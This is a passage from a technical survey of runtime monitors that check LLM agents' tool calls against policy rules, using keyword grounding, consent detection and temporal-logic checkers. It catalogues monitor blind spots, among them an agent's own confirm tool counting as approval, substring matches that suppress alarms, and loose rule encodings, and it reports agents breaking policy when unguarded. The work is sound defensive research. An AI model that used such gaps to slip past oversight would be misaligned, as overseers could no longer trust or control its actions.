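Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the translation with STAC's chain 395, the attack mentioned earlier in which the agent's own tool call counted as an approval. The agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`, in that order.

The first two names match none of the keywords that their program looks for, so those calls produce no event. The word "confirm" makes the third call an approval, and "delete" makes the fourth a destructive action. The monitor receives only this:

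```
@309 approval(395)
@310 destructive(395)
```

The number in brackets identifies the chain, so an approval in one chain can't authorize a deletion in another. The number after each @ sign is a position in a combined log of all the chains, not a time.

These two events satisfy the rule, so the monitor raises no alarm.

The translation keeps the type and order of the two calls but drops their arguments, their results and the whole dialogue, so the monitor can't check whether the agent deleted the same records it had asked about, or whether the confirmation tool returned yes or no.

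Dropping the two read-only calls doesn't affect this check, because the rule requires only that an approval come first. A monitor for a rule against emailing outsiders after reading a confidential file would have to keep read-only calls. Kekatos and colleagues do keep some arguments for other rules, such as the payee's account number for the known-payee rule.

If none of a chain's tool names match the lists, the chain produces no events and can't trigger an alarm. The monitor missed the harmful last step in 136 STAC chains. Most of these end in an action that the lists don't cover, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar.

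### How accurate the keywords are

To measure the accuracy of the keywords, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the detection results. The program assigned 30 risk types to these tools, and 27 were correct, a precision of 0.90. The hand labels contained 32 risk types, so recall was 0.84. The program did worst on tools that send data out, where it found four of six.

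These figures count every tool name once, but an error in a frequently used tool can affect many runs. The first list of approval words included "ack", meant to match tools for acknowledging something. The program matched any part of a name, so it counted `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals because "slack" contains "ack". Agents called these two tools 595 times in AgentDojo's Slack environment, and each call suppressed all later alarms in its run.

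Kekatos and colleagues fixed this error and a similar one involving the word "authorize", and detection of successful attacks in the Slack environment rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The corrected list still has weaknesses. For example, it includes "grant", so a tool named `grant_access` would count as an approval, although giving someone access may itself need approval.

They also repeated their tests of the five general rules with other ways of sorting the tools:

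| How the program sorted tools | AgentDojo attacks flagged | AgentDojo harmless runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels for the 54 tools, keywords for the rest | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring any tool that matched several risk types | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

Correcting the labels raised detection on AgentDojo by about 10 percentage points and false alarms by almost 15. The rules flag every risky action in AgentDojo, so recognising more of the risky tools also flags more legitimate work. More accurate grounding can't make a rule work when the recordings lack the events it depends on.

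Running a second monitor on the same events doesn't reveal grounding errors either. Four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, but all four received their events from the same keyword program.

### Deciding whether the user confirmed

A developer can list an agent's tools in advance, but a customer can agree in any words. Systems use three main methods to decide whether "the user confirmed" is true:

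| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The user's messages | True if a listed phrase appears | Misses paraphrases and accepts listed words used in another sense |
| Language model | The agent's offer, the user's reply and a question about them | A yes or no, or a probability | Misreads some messages, at a rate that is hard to establish |
| Structured confirmation | A button press or the result of an approval tool | A record of the approval | Needs a suitable interface and covers only what the record specifies |

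PCAS, the rule engine mentioned earlier, is an example of the keyword method. Palumbo and colleagues now call it FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events could have influenced which others. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. One of the airline rules is:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "book_reservation"), not UserConfirmed().
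```

This rule blocks a booking unless `UserConfirmed` is true. The published airline policy sets that value with the keyword lists that Kang and colleagues criticize. Suppose a list contains "yes" and "go ahead". The rule would block the booking of a customer who agrees by writing "sounds good, book it", because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so an unrecognised phrase has the same effect as no reply. The rule would also allow a booking after "yes, but how much are the bags?", even though the customer hasn't agreed yet.

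The airline rule also accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the user's earlier messages without tying it to a particular reservation, so a yes to one booking could permit another. The retail policy is stricter and lets an earlier confirmation carry over only if the agent's proposal matches the call's arguments and the specific order.

Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE blocked 27 calls for missing confirmation in 1,368 retail sessions on τ²-bench. They don't list missing confirmation among the reasons for blocked calls in 600 airline sessions. The airline agents may have asked for confirmation every time, but the looser rule would also have missed some lapses.

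These policies can help even when the grounding is rough. They raised average pass^4 from 58.0% to 67.3% in the airline domain and from 71.9% to 74.6% in retail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which newer models have since replaced. Gemini's airline score, however, fell from 76% to 68%.

### How much one missed phrase matters

The harm from a missed phrase depends on how the rule uses that phrase. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the written airline policy into Datalog five times and tested each version in 15 sessions. The agent succeeded in 67 of the 75 sessions. Seven of the eight failures occurred on one task, where the translated policy blocked a cancellation it should have allowed.

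The check for the customer's reason for cancelling didn't recognise the wording used in that task. The hand-written policy had the same weakness but passed every session, because it treats a covered reason as one of several ways to qualify. The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's most recent message to confirm the cancellation.

The developers' own check hadn't caught this. They had revised each policy until it matched a language model's verdicts on recorded sessions. Those sessions included only three attempted cancellations, and the model judged all three to be violations, so a policy that blocked every cancellation would have matched its verdicts.

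### Asking a language model

A language model can recognise agreement in words that nobody put on a list. FORGE lets a rule call a language model through a function named `llm_check`. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with a privacy rule. In their example, a manager's agent asks a personal agent whether Alex is free this week, and the first draft of the reply mentions his doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. The rule uses a model to check whether the text gives reasons for his absence or only times. FORGE blocks the draft, and the next one gives only times.

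A keyword list for this rule would need to cover every illness and family event that might come up. The same function could check whether a customer confirmed, but it would need the agent's offer as well as the customer's reply.

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that `llm_check` will sometimes be wrong and that its error rate under attack is unknown. If the model misses a customer's agreement, the guard blocks a legitimate action, but if it misses a private detail, the guard lets the detail out. LeanGuard's experiments showed that a model can also recognise that a customer agreed but leave out a limit the customer set.

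A yes-or-no label also hides how uncertain the model was. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that assigns a probability to each basic fact and carries these probabilities through the Datalog rules. Suppose a refund requires that the agent identified the customer, with probability 0.95, and that the customer confirmed, with probability 0.9. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A shop could have a person review any refund whose probability is below 0.9. This only helps if the original probabilities are accurate, and an overconfident model would still let bad refunds through.

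### Recording the confirmation directly

A structured confirmation, such as the button described earlier or a tool that returns an approval, removes most of the need for interpretation.

Palumbo and colleagues tested an approval tool in MALADE, a system of several agents that research drug side effects. An agent must get a supervisor's approval through the tool before it queries drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

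The agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, but this kind of check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The test shows that FORGE can enforce the order of two steps. It provides little evidence about whether anyone considered the requests, because FORGE's error message included an instruction to keep calling the approval tool until it succeeded.

Rules that check a structured record can still depend on keyword matching. In another FORGE example, an agent may share details of an unreleased product with a client only after a vice-president approves. The rule checks for a result from the approval tool that contains the word "approved", so a result of "not approved" would also match. The example relies on the tool recording nothing when the vice-president refuses.

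Whichever method a developer chooses, the monitor also has to identify who wrote each message. Palumbo and colleagues warn that simulated customers, other agents and intermediate software may all send messages under the same role, such as "user". A rule that relies on the role alone could count another agent's yes as the customer's. They also point out that a wrong assumption about a role or field name can keep a rule from ever matching, and so from blocking what it should, without producing an error.

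### What the benchmarks record

All of these methods need a trace that contains the relevant information. Kekatos and colleagues checked how many recordings in three benchmarks have the fields that history-dependent rules use:

| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
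| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after the action | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

Explicit approvals appear in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six of the 483 STAC chains and two of the 571 R-Judge records. The user sends only one message in each AgentDojo run and so can't reply to a proposal. The "user confirmation" matches in 4.6% of those runs presumably come from the wording of the original task.

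Because the timestamps are missing, a monitor can't check whether consent has expired or whether a limit such as two transfers in six hours has been exceeded. The order of calls is known, but two consecutive calls could be a second or a week apart.

### Why a single-turn benchmark has no approvals

To approve an action the agent proposes, the user needs a chance to respond. In AgentDojo, the user states a task and the agent then works alone until it finishes, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools requests an approval. The recordings therefore contain no approvals for better software to find, and an approval field added to them would always be empty.

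In a single-turn benchmark, a monitor can still check whether an action fits the original request, as FORGE's AgentDojo policy does. For example, the policy allows a deletion only if the user's message asked for something to be deleted, and it ignores any such request in an email or web page. It also checks the target of the action.

Adding the policy to GPT-4o with a simple defence that repeats the user's request reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The policy treats a request as permission given in advance, so these results don't measure how well a monitor recognises a customer's answer to a specific offer.

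STAC chains average 2.61 user messages, so they could contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues searched those messages for language that grants permission. A loose search found it in 70 chains (14.5%) and a stricter one in 39 (8.1%). Such language came before the harmful step, where it could have affected whether the step was allowed, in only three chains (0.6%). STAC's attacks get the agent to take the harmful step without going back to the user.

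τ-bench is very different because its policies require the agent to ask before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 of its recordings, which average 7.08 user messages each. In 1,039 (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before a mutating call. Every one of these messages followed an agent message with no tool call in it, so they appear to be real answers to proposals.

The recordings come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models, and the rate ranges from 46.5% to 65.4% depending on the model and domain. Only 88.7% of the recordings contain a mutating call, and about 59% of those have a recognised approval. In the other 41%, the agent may have acted without asking, or the customer may have agreed in words the search didn't recognise. The count can't distinguish between these cases, and a live monitor has the same grounding problem.

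τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks a monitor detects. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its back-and-forth conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels, which would let researchers test whether a monitor can distinguish an approved transfer from an attacker's.

### The twelve-field record

Kekatos and colleagues also propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. Different fields support different kinds of rule:

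| Fields | What a monitor can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Who did what, and in which order | The agent checked the policy before the refund |
| `object`, `recipient` | Whether two events concern the same thing or person | The approval and the refund are both for order 1182 |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a value came from and whether to trust it | The account number came from the bank's records |
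| `approval_id` | Which approval covers which action | The agent has not already used this approval |
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | Expiry, rate limits and activity across sessions | The customer agreed less than 24 hours ago |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Whether an action was allowed in the current state, and what it changed | The order had not already been refunded |

Existing benchmarks provide the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and recipient. To measure the effect of missing fields, Kekatos and colleagues hid fields from 1,545 of AgentDojo's banking runs and restored them in stages. Restoring the recipient produced the drop in false alarms reported earlier for the known-payee rule. The researchers couldn't test the stages that needed approvals or times because the runs contain neither.

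None of the twelve fields is for an amount, so a monitor couldn't check that the customer agreed to $40 rather than $25 unless the benchmark included the amount in another field. There is also no field for reversibility, although the audit counts its absence from existing benchmarks as a shortcoming.

Kekatos and colleagues argue that the record would be easy to produce, because the software that runs the agent has all twelve values when it makes a call. This is plausible for the tool, the time and the session. But a chat has no `approval_id` until something interprets "sounds good, book it" as approval of a particular booking.

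## How a temporal-logic monitor checks a rule

Once a program has turned a conversation into events, a monitor can check them against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. For many rules, the monitor can keep a small summary of past events, update it after each new event, and check the next call against it.

### Three operators for the past

Most rules about an agent's history need only three operators. In the table, p and q are statements that are true or false at each event, such as "the customer consents".

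| Operator | Symbol | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Previously p | ●p | p was true at the preceding event |
| Once p | ◆p | p is true now or was true at some earlier event |
| p since q | p S q | q is true now, or q was true at an earlier event and p has been true at every event after it, including now |

"Once" suits a rule such as "a refund requires an earlier policy check". "Since" suits permissions that can end. For example, under a rule that Kekatos and colleagues wrote, a building-control agent may set a temperature above 28 only if someone has switched maintenance mode on and nobody has switched it off since.

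"Previously" is easy to misuse because an unrelated event can come between two that belong together. Suppose the agent looks up order 1182, then looks up order 1190, and then proposes a change to order 1182. "Previously" checks only the event just before the proposal, which is the lookup of order 1190. LeanGuard, the Lean-based rule checker described earlier, lets a developer restrict an operator to the events for one customer, conversation or resource.

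### A consent rule, step by step

Suppose a company's agent may export a customer's data only if the customer has consented and has not withdrawn that consent since. In symbols:

□ (export → (¬withdraw S consent))

As before, □ means "always" and the arrow means "only if". The sign ¬ means "not".

To check this rule, the monitor stores one true-or-false value for the customer, which starts as false. It updates the value at each event:

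valid now = consent now, or (valid before and no withdrawal now)

This update gives the same answer as searching the whole history. If the consent is valid now, the customer either gave it at this event or gave it earlier and has not withdrawn it since. The stored value records whether an earlier consent was still valid at the preceding event, so the monitor only has to check for a withdrawal at this event.

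Two short traces show the update at work:

| Event | Trace A | Valid? | Trace B | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer consents | True | Customer consents | True |
| 2 | Agent looks up the account | True | Customer withdraws consent | False |
| 3 | Agent proposes the export | True, so allow | Agent proposes the export | False, so block |

The proposed export is identical in both traces. A rule that used "once consent" would allow both, because the customer did consent at some point in trace B.

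After event 2, the monitor could delete everything that came before, because any two histories that leave the same stored value get the same verdict on every later event. One bit per customer for each rule therefore replaces the whole history. A company with 10,000 customers needs 10,000 bits for this rule, whether each customer has sent one message or a thousand.

This is a stored flag like those discussed earlier, and a formula determines exactly when it changes. A longer rule needs one bit for each past operator, and the monitor updates the innermost operator's bit first.

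The formula also determines the outcome in cases that a written policy may leave open. A customer might write, "Stop the export I agreed to last week, but go ahead with today's." If the program that reads the message reports both a withdrawal and a consent, the stored value becomes true, because a consent at the current event overrides a withdrawal in the update. The monitor would then allow last week's export too, unless the events identify which export each part of the message concerns.

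The starting value also matters. A monitor that begins partway through a customer's history will treat an existing consent as missing and block the export until the customer consents again. With a prohibition, the same starting value can cause the monitor to miss a violation. If a rule forbids outside email after the agent reads a confidential file, a monitor that starts after the file was read will allow the email.

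### Adding a time limit

MonPoly is a monitoring program that reads a log of timestamped events and reports each violation of a formula. Its language, metric first-order temporal logic, adds time limits and data values to the three operators.

Kekatos and colleagues used it for a rule that consent to an export expires after 24 hours. They gave MonPoly a description of the violation:

```
export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))
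```

The letter o stands for the thing exported, and the numbers in square brackets are hours. MonPoly reports an export if there was no consent for the same o in the previous 24 hours. On their test log, it gave these results:

| Hour | Event | Age of the latest consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consent | | |
| 12 | Export | 12 hours | Pass |
| 48 | Export | 48 hours | Violation |
| 50 | Consent | | |
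| 60 | Export | 10 hours | Pass |

All three exports are identical, so only their timing changes the result. Because the researchers wrote the log themselves, it shows how the rule works but isn't evidence of how often agents act on expired consent.

One bit is no longer enough, but the monitor still doesn't need the full history. It can store the time of the latest consent and compare it with the current time when the agent proposes an export, so it doesn't have to do anything when the consent expires.

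Small details of the formula can change the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues describe the rule as requiring consent less than 24 hours old, but the interval [0,24] includes 24, so a consent exactly 24 hours old would pass. The formula also has no term for withdrawal. This version covers both expiry and withdrawal:

```
export(o) AND NOT ((NOT withdraw(o)) SINCE[0,24] consent(o))
```

To check it, the monitor stores the time of the latest consent and deletes that time if the customer withdraws.

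The same method works for rules about physical equipment. In another log that the researchers wrote, the agent may start a compressor only if it has opened a damper, a flap that controls airflow, within the previous three hours. MonPoly flagged a start that came four hours after the damper opened. Across the log's three rules, it flagged all six violations and none of the seven compliant actions.

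### Adding data

The known-payee rule described earlier allows a transfer only to a payee who has already appeared in account data. It applies to every possible payee, and the developer can't list them all in advance. In the form that MonPoly checks, the violation is:

```
transfer(p) AND NOT (ONCE known_payee(p))
```

The variable p must have the same value in both places. A record of one supplier's account therefore doesn't permit a transfer to another.

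A monitor can check this formula with a table of known payees. Suppose a session produces four events:

| Event | Stored payees after the event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| known_payee(A) | A | |
| known_payee(B) | A, B | |
| transfer(A) | A, B | Pass |
| transfer(C) | A, B | Violation for C |

At each transfer, the monitor checks whether the current call names a payee that is missing from the table. The table grows with the number of different payees, not the number of events.

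The `transfer(p)` term also keeps the calculation finite. On its own, `NOT (ONCE known_payee(p))` would match every account number that the session had not mentioned. With `transfer(p)` in front, the monitor has to consider only the payees in the current event. MonPoly can check a formula for this kind of problem before monitoring starts.

A missing variable can make a rule much weaker. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a permanent grant unless consent came first, and MonPoly flagged this grant. But their `consent()` has no variable, so the owner's earlier consent to anything would satisfy the rule. In a stricter version, the consent and the grant would share a variable.

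### Rules about what must happen next

Policies also contain duties, such as sending the customer a notice after a refund. Xiao and colleagues' rule checker, ContrAgent, uses linear temporal logic over finite traces, whose operators refer to the rest of the session: "next" (X), "eventually" (F), "always" (G) and "until" (U). The traces are finite because every session ends.

This logic can also express many rules about the past. "A refund requires an earlier policy check" becomes:

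(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The sign ∨ means "or", so the rule holds if there is no refund until a policy check, or no refund at all. The second option is necessary because "until" requires the check to happen eventually, and a session with no refund doesn't need a check.

A program can compile any such formula into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. The refund rule needs three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. When the automaton is in "waiting", a policy check moves it to "satisfied", a refund moves it to "violated", and any other event changes nothing. It never leaves either of those two states once it reaches them. The monitor only has to store the current state.

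A complicated formula can produce a very large automaton, so ContrAgent doesn't build the whole thing. After each event, it rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the session has to satisfy:

| Part of the formula | What replaces it after an event |
|---|---|
| A fact p | True or false, depending on the event |
| G p | The result for p, and G p |
| F p | The result for p, or F p |
| p U q | The result for q, or (the result for p, and p U q) |

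The line for "until" has the same structure as the update for "since" in the consent rule, but it looks forwards.

Take the rule G (refund → F notice), which requires a notice after every refund:

| Event | Formula for the rest of the session |
|---|---|
| Start | G (refund → F notice) |
| Look up the order | G (refund → F notice) |
| Refund | F notice, and G (refund → F notice) |
| Send the notice | G (refund → F notice) |

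The refund adds a duty to the formula, and the notice removes that duty. The monitor stores only the formula, which would not grow even if the agent made a hundred lookups between the refund and the notice.

ContrAgent reports a permanent violation when the formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this report can come late. For example, "F notice, and G ¬notice" both requires and forbids a notice, so no continuation can satisfy it. A simplifier that handles each part separately may miss the contradiction, and the agent could continue after compliance has become impossible.

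### Four verdicts on an unfinished session

Partway through a session, "satisfied" and "violated" are not precise enough, because later events can change the answer. ContrAgent distinguishes four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Every continuation complies | The policy check that must precede a refund has taken place |
| Currently satisfied | The session would comply if it ended now, but could still break the rule | The agent has made one of at most two transfers |
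| Currently violated | The session would break the rule if it ended now, but could still comply | The agent has issued a refund but not yet sent the notice |
| Permanently violated | No continuation complies | The agent issued a refund before the policy check |

ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. If it blocked every call that left a rule currently violated, it would stop all refunds, because the notice always comes after the refund. When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final.

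Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two formulas. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must do in return, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. If the policy service supplies invalid data, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a fault in the agent. This helps a developer decide which component to fix.

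### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A guard can refuse a tool call, but it can't make the agent send a notice. Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce under this limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitors observe a program's steps and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. His findings are essentially the same if the monitor replaces the forbidden step with a permitted one, so they also apply to a guard that blocks one call and lets the agent continue.

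Schneider derives three conditions from the way such a monitor works:

1. The monitor observes only one run. The rule must therefore be one that a run satisfies or breaks by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
2. The monitor doesn't know what comes next. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, because the run could end before a later step puts things right.
3. The monitor has to stop a bad run at some definite point, so every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps.

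Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. In Schneider's example, a program must not send a message after reading a file. An automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", enforces this by blocking sends in the second state.

"No refund before a policy check" is also a safety property, because a refund call made before the check is itself the violation, and the monitor can block it. "After a refund, eventually send a notice" is not a safety property, because the agent can still send the notice later in the session. Stopping the agent right after the refund would guarantee that it never sends one, so the monitor has to wait until the session ends to check this rule.

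A rule with a deadline is violated at a definite moment. Schneider notes that a guarantee that every user eventually gets access to a shared resource is not a safety property, but it becomes one if the wait has a set limit. Similarly, if a notice must follow a refund within 24 hours, a monitor could detect when that time has passed without one.

Detecting the missed deadline is not the same as preventing it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), point out that a monitor can stop a program but can't stop the clock. They separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and compare two rules:

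- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until the time has passed.
- A delivery must follow each request within three units of time. A monitor can't enforce this, because the violation happens when the clock advances, and stopping the program doesn't produce the delivery.

An agent's guard can prevent tool calls, but it can only observe customers' messages and the passing of time. It can therefore enforce the 24-hour consent rule, because the violation is an export it can refuse, but it cannot enforce a 24-hour notice rule.

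One way around this is to count the deadline in tool calls. ContrAgent supports rules that require a particular tool to be the agent's next action. After the refund, it prompts the agent to send the notice and rejects any other call until the agent does. The agent can still end the session without sending it. For rules with "eventually", ContrAgent checks for unfinished duties at the end of the session and prompts the agent to complete them. If the agent still doesn't, ContrAgent records a failure.

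A more reliable solution is to have the refund tool send the notice itself. Basin and colleagues mention monitors that can insert actions as well as stop them. Such a monitor could send the notice when the agent fails to.

Schneider's first condition also excludes rules about leaks. Whether a confidential file influenced an email depends on what the email would have contained if the file had been different, which a single run doesn't show. Monitors that prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding outside email after the agent reads the file.

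### How three systems check a call

ContrAgent rewrites its formulas before the tool runs. If it rejects a call, it removes that call from its record, so the attempt doesn't count towards any limit. It then returns the name of the contract and a short explanation, for example that the agent has to call the policy-check tool first. A developer can also set a contract to substitute a safer call or refer the decision to a person.

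Agent-C checks a call while the model is still producing it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe the procedure:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C discards any argument of the wrong type and has the model generate it again.
2. Agent-C looks up any current facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order.
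3. It combines the earlier events, the proposed call and the rules into one logical formula.
4. Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, determines whether any continuation of the session could satisfy all the rules.
5. If a compliant continuation exists, the agent makes the call. Otherwise, Agent-C removes the call from the model's output and tries again.

For instance, a rule can require the agent to look up a customer successfully before opening an order, and require that the order belong to that customer. If the model proposes opening the order first, Z3 finds no way to continue that satisfies the rule, because any later lookup would come after the order.

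Removing part of a model's output requires access to the probabilities of its possible next words. Commercial providers don't fully supply these, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt to their models instead. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error that the model receives on its next try.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C accepts leaves at least one compliant continuation, and that every session that ends normally complies with the rules. A session that ends with an error may leave a duty unfinished. The continuation that Z3 finds is only logically possible, so the agent may be unable to carry it out. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C will allow it to open one even if the tool for closing files is broken.

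The proof also doesn't cover mistakes in writing the rules. The retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's account. For the second option, Agent-C's formula only checks that the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", so it would accept someone else's gift card. The benchmark's tools would still reject that card.

LeanGuard uses only the past operators and evaluates each rule on a recorded history. Sankar and colleagues prove that the evaluator always gives the answer the logic defines. For the proof, they connect the evaluator to an existing Lean library for temporal logic, whose operators refer to the future. They list the history from newest event to oldest, so that moving forward through the list means moving back in time. "Once" then becomes "eventually", and "since" becomes "until".

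This proof rules out programming errors in the evaluator, such as checking the wrong end of a time window. Like Agent-C's proof, it doesn't show that the rules match the company's written policy. Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so nothing needs to be proved when the agent makes a call.

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, it meets every requirement that applies, no prohibition applies and no error occurred. The condition on errors matters for rules that contain "not". Suppose a rule requires that the customer has not revoked a confirmation, and the record of revocations is missing. A checker that treated missing data as false would find no revocation and allow the call. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the call.

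The three systems differ mainly in what they compute at each call and how they treat unfinished duties:

| System | Computation for a proposed call | Treatment of "eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Rewrites the remaining formulas | Reminds the agent at the end, then records a failure |
| Agent-C | Solves a formula that includes every earlier event | Ends the session with an error if a duty remains |
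| LeanGuard | Evaluates the past operators on the recorded history | Has no such operator |

Agent-C's formula grows with the session, although Z3 can reuse work from earlier checks.

Because the rules are formulas, a developer can also check them for conflicts before deploying the agent. ContrAgent tests whether any session could satisfy all its contracts together. If none could, it lists the smallest groups of contracts that conflict, such as one that limits a tool to five calls and another that requires more than seven.

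This test misses some bad combinations of rules. If one rule requires a notice before each refund and another requires a refund before each notice, the agent can never issue a refund. The test would still pass, because a session with no refunds and no notices satisfies both rules.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that observe a run as it happens. A checker with the agent's whole plan has information about future steps, so it can also test rules with "eventually". CaMeL, described earlier, has a model write such a plan as a short program before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in CaMeLoT, which adds a check between planning and execution:

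1. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a set of states, one for each point in the program, with a separate path for each outcome of an "if" statement.
2. It labels the states with the tools called there and whether their arguments come from trusted sources.
3. A program called nuXmv tests each rule on every path through the states.
4. If a path breaks a rule, nuXmv returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT turns it into written feedback, and the model revises the plan, up to a set number of times.

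The rules are written in computation tree logic, which can distinguish what happens on every path from what happens on at least one. One rule for the security-alert agent requires that whenever the agent creates an incident ticket, it must eventually resolve or escalate the incident on every path that follows. If a plan opens a ticket and then stops, it fails this check before the agent acts.

Another rule requires the agent to disconnect the affected computer from the network at some point. This rule catches a plan that omits this step, which might happen if an attacker persuades the agent to do nothing.

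CaMeLoT can't predict how many times a loop will repeat, so it allows for any number. This avoids missing a violation but may reject a safe plan. It also can't use facts known only during the run, such as who has permission to read a shared file. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo as checks on the plan and left the other six to CaMeL's checks during the run.

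Steps in a complete plan can also fail, for example if the tool that resolves an incident returns an error. A customer-service agent that decides each step after reading the customer's latest message has no complete plan to check.

### Sums and rates

In propositional temporal logic, basic facts can only be true or false, and each rule compiles to an automaton with a fixed number of states. This is enough for "at most two transfers", which needs states for zero, one, two and more than two. A $100 limit on total refunds, counted in cents, would need 10,001 states for the permitted totals alone. "Refunds must never exceed what the customer has paid" can't be expressed this way if payments have no upper limit.

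ContrAgent keeps the numbers outside the automaton. A counter stores the running total, and at each event a program compares it with the limit. The formula receives only the result, such as whether the total is at most $100.

In the earlier example of three $40 refunds, ContrAgent would block the third and return the counter to $80. The customer could still receive a $20 refund, which would be impossible if the blocked attempt stayed in the total.

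Xiao and colleagues' built-in facts include the number of calls to a tool and the total number of tokens (pieces of text) the model has used. There is no built-in total for money across several calls, so a shop would have to add one. With Agent-C, the developer could write a function that fetches the total from the shop's database.

Rates combine a count with a time limit. Kekatos and colleagues' rule that an agent may operate a device at most twice in six hours looks like this in MonPoly, again as a description of the violation:

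```
(c <- CNT s; d (ONCE[0,6] actuate(d,s))) AND c >= 3
```

For each device d, MonPoly counts the commands from the previous six hours and reports a violation when the count c reaches three. Each command needs its own number s, because otherwise MonPoly would count repeated commands to one device as a single command. A monitor for this rule has to store the time of each recent command as well as the count, so that it can remove commands older than six hours.

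LeanGuard's rules can include arithmetic, which Sankar and colleagues also use to repair calls that break a limit. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, a search program can suggest 40 and prove that the rules allow it. LeanGuard doesn't yet run this search during a session. A smaller amount is acceptable only if it still does what the user wanted, and if the call needs the customer's confirmation, the customer would also have to confirm the new amount.

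## How temporal-logic monitors perform on agent benchmarks

Agents guarded by Agent-C, ContrAgent or LeanGuard, the three monitors described in the previous section, broke almost none of the enforced rules in benchmark tests. This is largely by design, since the monitors are built to block any call their rules forbid. The tests are more informative about how often unguarded agents break the rules, how many tasks guarded agents still complete, and what the rules leave out.

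### Agent-C on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on all 165 τ-bench tasks. For each domain, they added 17 adversarial tasks in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids, such as details of another customer's order. Their two main measures are conformance, the share of runs that follow the encoded rules, and utility, the share that follow the rules and complete the task.

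Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both. The adversarial tasks pull down the unguarded averages, and on ordinary retail tasks both models already followed the rules more than 90% of the time:

| Model and ordinary tasks | Conformance, unguarded | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, unguarded | Utility, Agent-C |
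|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The small gains in utility are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. Some of the gain may come from preventing violations rather than from completing more tasks.

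On the adversarial tasks, the unguarded Claude agent did what the customer wanted in 5 of 17 retail cases and 2 of 17 airline cases. With Agent-C, neither model did so in any of these cases.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guards on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AgentSpec checks calls against hand-written rules, and the researchers gave it the same policies in its own rule language. DynaGuard is a language model that judges the agent against the written policy. The results for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three models they tested, were:

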